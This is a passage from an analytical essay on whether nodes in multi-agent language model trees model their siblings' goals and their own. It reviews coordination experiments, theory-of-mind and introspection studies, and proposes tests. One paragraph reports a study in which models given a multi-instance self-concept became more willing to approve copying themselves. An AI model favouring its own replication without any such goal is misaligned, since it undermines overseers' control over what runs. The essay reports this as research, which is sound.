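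The game is hard for agents that all think alike. Suppose ten agents' guesses must add up to 64, and each agent keeps halving the range that is left. They all guess 25, then 12, 6, 9 and 7. Ten sixes make 60 and ten sevens make 70, so they can alternate between 6 and 7 forever. To reach 64, six agents need to guess 6 and four need to guess 7, but they have no way of agreeing who does which.

Riedl compared three prompts. The plain one explained the game and recommended halving the range. The persona prompt added a character, such as a Serbian engineer in Berlin who likes classical music. The third kept the persona and told the agent, as a secondary approach, to think about what the others might guess and what roles they might be playing, and to adjust its guess to complement theirs. Riedl ran 200 groups on each prompt with OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

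These groups were flat, since no agent set another a task or reported to it. At most, they were like siblings in a tree whose parent adds up their answers and sends them all the same one-word reply. The experiment can't show how a parent would use a model of its child's goal, or how such models would work across several levels.

### Measuring synergy

Riedl wanted to know whether a group was more than a collection of separate guessers. The measures start from a way of dividing up the information that two agents give about some target:

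I(X₁, X₂; Y) = Red + Un₁ + Un₂ + Syn

X₁ and X₂ are what the two agents do now, and Y is what we want to predict. Red, or redundancy, is information about Y that we could get from either agent. Un₁ is information that only the first agent gives us, and Un₂ is information that only the second gives us. Syn, or synergy, is information that we get only by looking at both agents together. The lamp that switches at each press of a button is pure synergy.

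One of Riedl's tests measures how much of each pair of agents' joint next move is predictable only from both together. Another measures whether the group's error (its total minus the target) predicts the next error better than the separate guesses do when their contributions are added up. A third measures how well any three agents together predict the group's next error. This shows how closely the agents' behaviour is tied to the group's result, which may or may not involve synergy. Riedl compared the scores with those from shuffled data to account for chance patterns.

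| GPT-4.1 groups | Plain | Persona | Persona and thinking about others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups with significant synergy between pairs | 37% | 44% | 18% |
| Three agents together predict the group's error | Not detectably | Not detectably | Clearly |
| Lasting differences between agents | Fewest | More | Most |

The success rate didn't differ significantly between the three prompts. On the second measure, all three conditions scored above zero when the groups were pooled, but only about 3.5% of individual groups passed at the 5% level, fewer than chance alone would normally produce.

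The instruction to think about others led the agents to settle into steadier roles and made the group more predictable. It's much less clear that it made them more synergistic. They did worse on the main pairwise measure, and Riedl describes them as converging on a shared pattern that makes their behaviour partly redundant. But in a stricter analysis, which compared the groups with agents that search independently, only the groups with this instruction showed significant synergy. Neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success by itself, but the two together did.

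Riedl also ran 100 groups per prompt with each of four other models. The table gives the share that found the number.

| Model | Plain | Persona | Persona and thinking about others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11% | 14% | 5.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53% | 59% | 61% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60% | 75% | 71% |
| Qwen3 | 51% | 71% | 58% |

The last two columns differ only in the instruction to think about others. Three of the four models succeeded less often with the instruction, though gaps of a few points could easily be chance. The gap is widest for Qwen3, which reasons at length before it answers. Its agents often got stuck in loops. An agent would consider that the others might have changed their guesses, conclude that it couldn't know, and reread the instructions. Some escaped by treating the others as constant, which is a sensible place to stop the regress. Riedl had to add a line telling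 agents to repeat their last guess if they reconsidered it more than once.

Some of the agents' written reasoning does look like other-modelling. One agent expected clever teammates to guess on either side of its own number. But the measures use only the guesses, and ten simple machines that adjusted their guesses by different fixed amounts might also develop stable roles. Riedl warns against inferring sophisticated thought from synergy, since very simple systems can show synergy too. Riedl also notes that the study used only one task, that such quantities are hard to estimate from short games, and that measuring pairs misses synergy among larger sets. The study did not aim to show that a group beats a single agent. One agent guessing the total alone could find any number from 0 to 500 in at most nine guesses.

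Riedl and Rosas (2026) return to this experiment in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*. They propose calling a system's behaviour emergent only if the system carries synergistic information about outcomes that matter for its task. They also write that prompting agents to think about others "shifts coordination toward synergy dominance", a stronger claim than the original numbers support. They accept that the theory doesn't specify what counts as a part, which target to predict or what time step to use. Anyone looking for Markov blankets has to make similar choices.

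### Knowing what others think and acting on it

A prompt can create an other-model only if the language model uses the information in the prompt. Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, separate recognising what someone believes from predicting what she will do. Suppose a carton of milk has gone sour but looks normal, and a customer carries it to the till. We can ask whether she knows that the milk is sour, and whether she will pay for it or complain. On a test of this kind, Llama 3.1 8B recognised people's mental states 99.4% of the time but predicted their behaviour only 28.9% of the time. Each question had two possible answers, so random guessing would have been right about half the time. Perhaps the model predicted what someone who knew all the facts would do.

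A reminder about the person's mental state raised the second figure to 63.2%, so wording can recover much of the lost performance. But when Saxena and colleagues gave the model solved examples instead, it got better at predicting behaviour but worse at judging whether people had acted sensibly. They tested only small open models, which are much less capable than the leading ones.

Instructions have had less effect in some other experiments. *Belief Without Behavior* (2026) reports on 16 models that handle both images and text. Telling them to reason at a particular order of theory of mind produced no reliable change in how they coordinated. This was partly because most of them couldn't give clear nonverbal signals, which is a separate problem from failing to model a partner. In *Evaluating Theory of Mind and Internal Beliefs in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Kostka and Chudziak, 2026), three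 agents delivered food, medicine and security to the districts of a simulated city. In some runs, each agent kept private notes on what it expected the others to do. These notes sometimes helped better models coordinate, but weaker models often made false predictions and got in one another's way. In *Doing Things with Words* (2025), agents running on GPT-4o-mini failed to use other agents' beliefs even when the experimenters supplied them. The models in these last two studies date from 2024 or earlier, so their failures are weak evidence about current systems.

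*Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (Ackerman, 2026) gives better evidence because the 28 models had to act, not just answer questions about beliefs. Each played a text game in which characters move objects between containers and enter and leave a room. At the end, one character must name what is in a container. The player can tell or ask a character something, which loses half a point, or pass, which loses nothing. For example, if a teammate left before someone swapped the ball for a banana, the player should tell him about the swap. If he saw the swap, telling him wastes half a point. If the character who must answer is an opponent, the player should keep quiet or lie.

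When they had to choose immediately, models older than GPT-5 did no better than chance. The most recent ones matched Ackerman's ten human participants at modelling others. They did worse when the characters' knowledge changed more often, but not when the story contained more irrelevant events, which suggests that they were tracking who knew what. Most of the game concerns knowledge, though, and only the comparison of teammates with opponents tests whether a player considers what others want.

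*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists three possible reasons for the gap between knowing and doing. A model may lack the ability, have it but use it only when prompted, or represent beliefs without connecting them to its choices. Saxena and colleagues' reminder worked, which fits the second explanation, at least for that model and test. If the third is right, a longer description of the other nodes won't help much.

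### What a node knows about itself

Ackerman's game also has a task in which the player itself must name the object. The player should ask its teammate if things may have changed while it was out of the room. People found this no harder than the other tasks, but no model did clearly better than chance when it had to choose immediately. When they could write out their reasoning first, the best models were nearly perfect. In a tree, a node's written reasoning is part of the node, so a self-model that exists only in that reasoning still counts, as long as it guides what the node does. A node that must reply immediately may not have a self-model.

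Researchers disagree about whether language models also have privileged access to their own states, which *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) explains as a way of knowing those states that others don't have. For example, a person can tell that she is hungry without watching what she eats. In one experiment, a model estimated its own temperature, the setting that controls how random its output is. But another model that read the same text could estimate it just as well, so the first had not shown privileged access.

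Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, raise the same doubt about two better-known kinds of experiment. In the first, models predict labels that researchers derive from the models' internal activity. They found that simple classifiers did equally well from the input text alone. In the second, models detect tampering with their internal states, but the models couldn't reliably distinguish this from tampering with the input. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026), however, reports that leading models do have privileged access to how they would respond, although the ability doesn't carry over easily from one task or model to another.

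The two sides are partly discussing different things. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends reserving "introspection" for access to internal states and using "self-modelling" for a model's predictions of how it would behave in some situation. The thick account requires neither in full, because a node can read its own goal in its prompt, where anyone else could read it too. Introspection would matter if training had given the model an aim that isn't in the prompt. The node's self-model would then be incomplete, though people's often are too.

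The prompt also has to specify what "you" refers to. In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026), unmodified models treated an identical deployment as themselves in fewer than 1% of responses. This changed when models had a description of themselves as something that can exist in several places, such as a set of parameters. These models also became more willing to approve copying themselves, although nobody had given them such a goal. *A case for LLMs as Self-predictors* cites another experiment, in which changing the identity in a model's instructions affected its behaviour about as much as changing its goal. If a node takes itself to be the underlying model, all 13 nodes are the same self and it has no others to represent. A prompt for the thick account should therefore identify each node with its own call and goal.

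### Whose model is it?

Although the designer wrote the list of goals, it can still be the node's own model of the other nodes if it guides what the node does. People also learn much of what they know about their colleagues' goals from job descriptions and introductions that somebody else wrote. But text in a prompt isn't enough, because a list that the node ignores is not an other-model.

A node can also work out the others' goals for itself. In 2024, Cross, Xiang and colleagues, in *Hypothetical Minds*, built an agent that had no information about the strategies of the agents it met. It wrote down several guesses about each one, used every guess to predict that agent's next move, and updated the guess's score V by

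V ← V + 0.3 × (r − V)

where r is 1 if the prediction was right and −1 if it was wrong. Once a guess scored above 0.7, the agent planned around it. Starting from zero, four correct predictions in a row raise the score to 0.76, and one mistake then lowers it to about 0.23. The designers supplied this procedure, but they didn't supply its conclusions.

Another worry is that the node only imitates an agent. In *The Talking of the Bot with Itself*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner argues that a language model imitates a stable agent only while its prompt makes such behaviour the most likely continuation. He points out that a chatbot can reply angrily to an insult, but the anger disappears if you delete the insult. He is describing "pure" language models such as GPT-3 and acknowledges that the description may not fit more recent ones.

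Within a tree, much of this is harmless. A node's prompt normally stays the same while it works, so its goal lasts as long as the job does. An other-model is defined by what a state does, not by whether the node is sincere. Someone playing a cheerful waiter in a real café still has to remember who ordered the soup. Unlike the two sisters in the novel, each node also has its own working, which its siblings can't read.

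The worry is more serious if the performance is only verbal. A node might write that it will consider its sibling's needs and then do what it would have done anyway. Reid and colleagues share Grinbaum's doubts about agents' own explanations, so evidence about nodes has to come from their choices.

### Predicting a copy

Nodes that run on the same model might also predict one another simply because they are alike. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) works out what follows when agents reason this way. It uses a similarity value b, which is the probability, from one agent's point of view, that the other will change its move in the same way if the first changes its own. Suppose two nodes can each share a resource or grab it. Both get 3 if they share and 1 if they both grab. If only one grabs, it gets 5 and the other gets nothing. A node that is thinking of switching from sharing to grabbing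 expects

b × 1 + (1 − b) × 5

This is at most 3 when b is at least ½, so sufficiently similar nodes have a reason to keep sharing. If b is 1, exact copies always settle on the common choice that is best for everyone.

Two copies can match each other's moves without either having a model of the other. But exact copies need the same model, surrounding software and prompt, and the prompts proposed here give the nodes different goals. Similarity also doesn't help when a task requires a division of labour, as in the guessing game or the puzzle with three jobs. Riedl and Rosas argue more generally that clones can supply only redundant information.

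A node could make better use of the resemblance by working out what it would do if it had its sibling's goal, and predicting that the sibling will do the same. To do this, it must keep the sibling's goal separate from its own. It then has an other-model, even though it uses itself to make the prediction, much as people do when they imagine themselves in someone else's position.

### Changing one goal

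An experiment could answer the question the objections leave open by changing a sibling's goal, keeping everything else the same, and checking whether the node's choices change in the way the new goal requires. This is the test used earlier on the thermostat and boiler, except that the node learns of the change from its prompt.

The choice should depend on more than a single word in that prompt. Suppose the cost node has time to price only one route, and its figure is useful only if the roadworks node recommends the same route. The options are Mill Street and a riverside road with moderate traffic. The prompt gives the roadworks node's goal and what it believes about Mill Street. The cost node should then price these routes:

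| The roadworks node wants to | It believes Mill Street is busy | It believes Mill Street is closed to traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt as few drivers as possible | Riverside | Mill Street |
| Put trams where most drivers will see them | Mill Street | Riverside |

Predicting the route requires both the goal and the belief, so a node that responds to only one of them will be right half the time. If it is right nearly every time across the four cases, it is combining the two as a model of another agent would.

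A language model's output varies between runs and can change with trivial rewording of the prompt, so the experimenter should repeat each case and include rewordings that keep the goal the same. Suppose the node prices the riverside in 90 runs out of 100. If that falls to 15 when the sibling's goal changes, but only to 86 when the same goal is reworded, the goal is making the difference. In a harder version, the prompt leaves out the goal and shows only what the roadworks node has been asking for, such as traffic counts or the number of drivers who pass each corner. If the node's choices still changed with the sibling's goal, that would also answer the objection about the designer's text.

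Testing the node's model of its own goal takes more care, because a thermostat also changes its behaviour when somebody changes its set point, and it has no self-model. The experimenter should look at what the node does with its goal besides pursuing it. Suppose the cost node's goal changes from finding the cheapest workable line to finding a figure that the town is unlikely to exceed. When it writes a prompt for a child that looks up the price of steel, it should ask for the high end of the range, not the low end. Copying its goal word for word into the child's prompt would prove little. The experimenter could also tell the cost node that the roadworks node still represents the cost node's goal as finding the cheapest line. If the cost node corrects the mistake when it matters, and otherwise leaves it alone, it is representing both its own goal and another node's view of it.

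Even then, behaviour alone would leave some doubt about the mechanism. *Agentic Large Language Models* suggests that the decisive experiment would alter a model's internal representation of a belief while it plays a game such as Hanabi. In Hanabi, players see everyone's cards but their own and help one another with hints. If the model's play changed to fit the altered belief, the representation would be guiding its choices. Researchers could likewise alter a model's representation of a sibling's goal.

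The whole tree is a society on the thick account only if every node passes. If each of 13 nodes passed independently 95% of the time, all 13 would pass in about 51% of runs. Nodes that share a model would probably tend to fail together, so the figure could be higher.
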